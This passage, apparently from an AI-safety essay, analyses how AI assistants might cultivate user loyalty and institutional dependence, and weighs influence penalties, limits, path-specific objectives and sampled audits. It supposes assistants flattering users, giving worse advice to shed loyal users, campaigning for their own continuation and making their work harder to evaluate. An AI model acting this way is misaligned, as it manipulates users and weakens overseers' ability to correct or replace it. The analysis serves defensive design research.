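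Limits also leave existing loyalty in place, as does a penalty that compares each action with doing nothing. A penalty on all accumulated loyalty would give the assistant a reason to drive loyal users away, perhaps by giving them worse advice. A more promising response is to make loyalty less useful to the assistant. If two administrators must approve every grant of access, winning over one of them achieves little. If a company fixes a model's retirement date at release, petition signatures are less useful to the model. In the illustration, the system no longer benefits from cultivating influence once a unit of it is worth less than 0.7 to the system. Organizations can introduce such rules without estimating how loyal people are, and the rules also protect against existing loyalty.

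Limits on an assistant's influence over people may leave it free to gain influence over institutions that depend on it. Suppose a firm sends all its payments through the invoice agent. No employee is fond of the agent, and it remembers nothing personal, but switching it off would stop the firm from paying its suppliers. Limits on attachment wouldn't reduce this dependence. Measurement works better here than it does for personal loyalty, because the firm can turn the agent off for a day and see what fails. It can then keep a second provider or train staff to do the work by hand.

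Loyalty can also pass from the assistant to the company behind it. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss customer goodwill as an asset that may be impossible to measure. They cite studies showing that electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure. They suggest that employing salespeople lets the company keep the goodwill they create. An AI company that encouraged users to trust its brand instead of a particular persona would similarly increase its own influence while reducing the model's.

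Limits also don't stop an assistant from gaining influence by being useful. In the illustration, influence that arises from good work takes no extra effort to cultivate, so the system gains 0.6 from each unit. To remove that gain, the penalty would have to count more than half of this influence, which would discourage good work. Developers should accept this kind of influence and reduce the danger by making it easy for people to check advice and switch to another assistant.

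The people who set the limits may also rely on the assistant, as Oberman acknowledges. Measurement is no safer, since auditors use AI too, as Sharma and colleagues did when they studied Claude. One advantage of limits is that a developer can fix them before anyone has come to rely on the model. Weitzman noted that an agency controlling prices can adjust more flexibly than a legislature setting quantities, but may be more likely to give in to special interests. Similarly, a penalty weight that a company revises every few months would give devoted users more chances to press for a lower one. Requiring people who don't use the product to approve any change would help with both penalties and limits.

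### Giving no credit for changing the user

Developers could also train the assistant so that it earns nothing by influencing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for anything they call delicate, meaning that designers cannot easily say what state it should be in and that deliberate interference could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are one example. Ordinary training credits an action with all its effects on the reward. A path-specific objective leaves out the effects that pass through the delicate part:

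ordinary objective: U(a, Zₐ)

path-specific objective: U(a, Z₀)

U is the total reward, a is the action, and Zₐ is the state of the delicate part after that action. Z₀ is the state that part would be in under a default action or policy.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path would give 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific objective scores every plan as though the person were still blocking the short path, so pushing earns nothing and the agent takes the long path.

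The same change works in Oberman's model if the developer treats reliance as delicate. The adviser's reward becomes q(m) + α × ε₀, where ε₀ is what reliance would have been if the adviser had answered plainly. A cultivating message still lowers the reward by c but no longer raises the second term. If c is positive, cultivation is never worthwhile for the adviser, however patient it is and however long the session lasts. In the illustration, the credited value of a unit of influence falls from 1 to 0, and cultivating it lowers the reward by 0.7. Unlike a short reward period, this objective would still reward an assistant for a software project that succeeds three months later.

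Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' interests as delicate and tried three ways of estimating how those interests would have developed by default. All three slowed the change in users' interests without much loss of accuracy. None stopped it, because people in the simulation become more interested in whatever they see, and even random recommendations had some effect. Swapping recommenders between groups of users, as Krueger and colleagues had done, slowed the change at first but eventually increased it, apparently because it made the recommenders more accurate.

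The recommenders could still earn credit by building users' loyalty, which Farquhar and colleagues considered a fair reward for good service. Loyalty changed about as fast as before. A developer who wanted to restrain an influence reserve would have to treat loyalty as delicate too, so the method depends on a moral judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

It also requires a causal model of how the user would have changed under the default. Experiments alone generally cannot provide this model when effects unfold over many steps, and the user's beliefs and feelings are hard to observe. A cruder version holds the user's state fixed at its starting point. A developer could approximate this by asking people who have never used the assistant to rate its replies. They do not yet rely on it, so earlier cultivation could not raise their ratings. But people who are new to the assistant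 also like flattery, so this method would still leave an incentive to flatter them.

Two gaps remain even if the training works perfectly. An assistant that is merely useful will still gain people's trust as a side effect. And in the ice-cream example, the agent still takes the short path if the person falls into the river for some other reason. Similarly, an assistant with this objective would have no reason to win people's loyalty but could still use loyalty it already had. A ban on campaigning for its own continuation would prevent one such use.

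### Limits by default, with sampled audits

Modest improvements to both the penalty and the limits can remove the gain from cultivation when improving only one would not. In the illustration, raising the counted share from 0.2 to 0.3 still leaves a gain of 0.1, and raising the cost from 0.3 to 0.45 leaves a gain of 0.15. Making both changes produces a loss of 0.05. A developer could therefore include a rough, deliberately high estimate of influence in the penalty and rely on narrow limits for the rest. The estimate would still be open to gaming, so the developer should not relax the limits merely because the penalty falls.

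Another combination keeps measurement out of training. Every user would get an assistant that cannot claim to need them, campaign for its own survival or carry personal details into unrelated work. Before a major release, an outside auditor would randomly assign volunteers to this version or one with a single limit removed. After several months, the auditor would ask both groups for the same harmless favour, such as signing a petition. A difference in compliance would show how much influence the limit prevents. If there was no difference, the developer could consider dropping a limit that seriously inconveniences users.

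A default limit restrains effects too small for an audit to detect, while an audit can reveal large failures of the limit that might otherwise go unnoticed. The auditor would need to vary the favours used in the test and keep them secret from the developer, so that the developer could not select a version that merely does well on the test.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the better an employer can measure performance, the more private activities it should permit. A developer could likewise start with strict limits and relax them where repeated audits find little effect. It might, for example, let an AI tutor remember a pupil's interests before letting an AI companion remember everything.

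More capable models might call for the opposite. Wang and Huang conjecture, with only a partial argument, that beyond some level of ability a system gains more by making its work harder to evaluate than by doing it better. If they are right, a reassuring audit of a more capable model would be weaker evidence that its limits could safely be relaxed.
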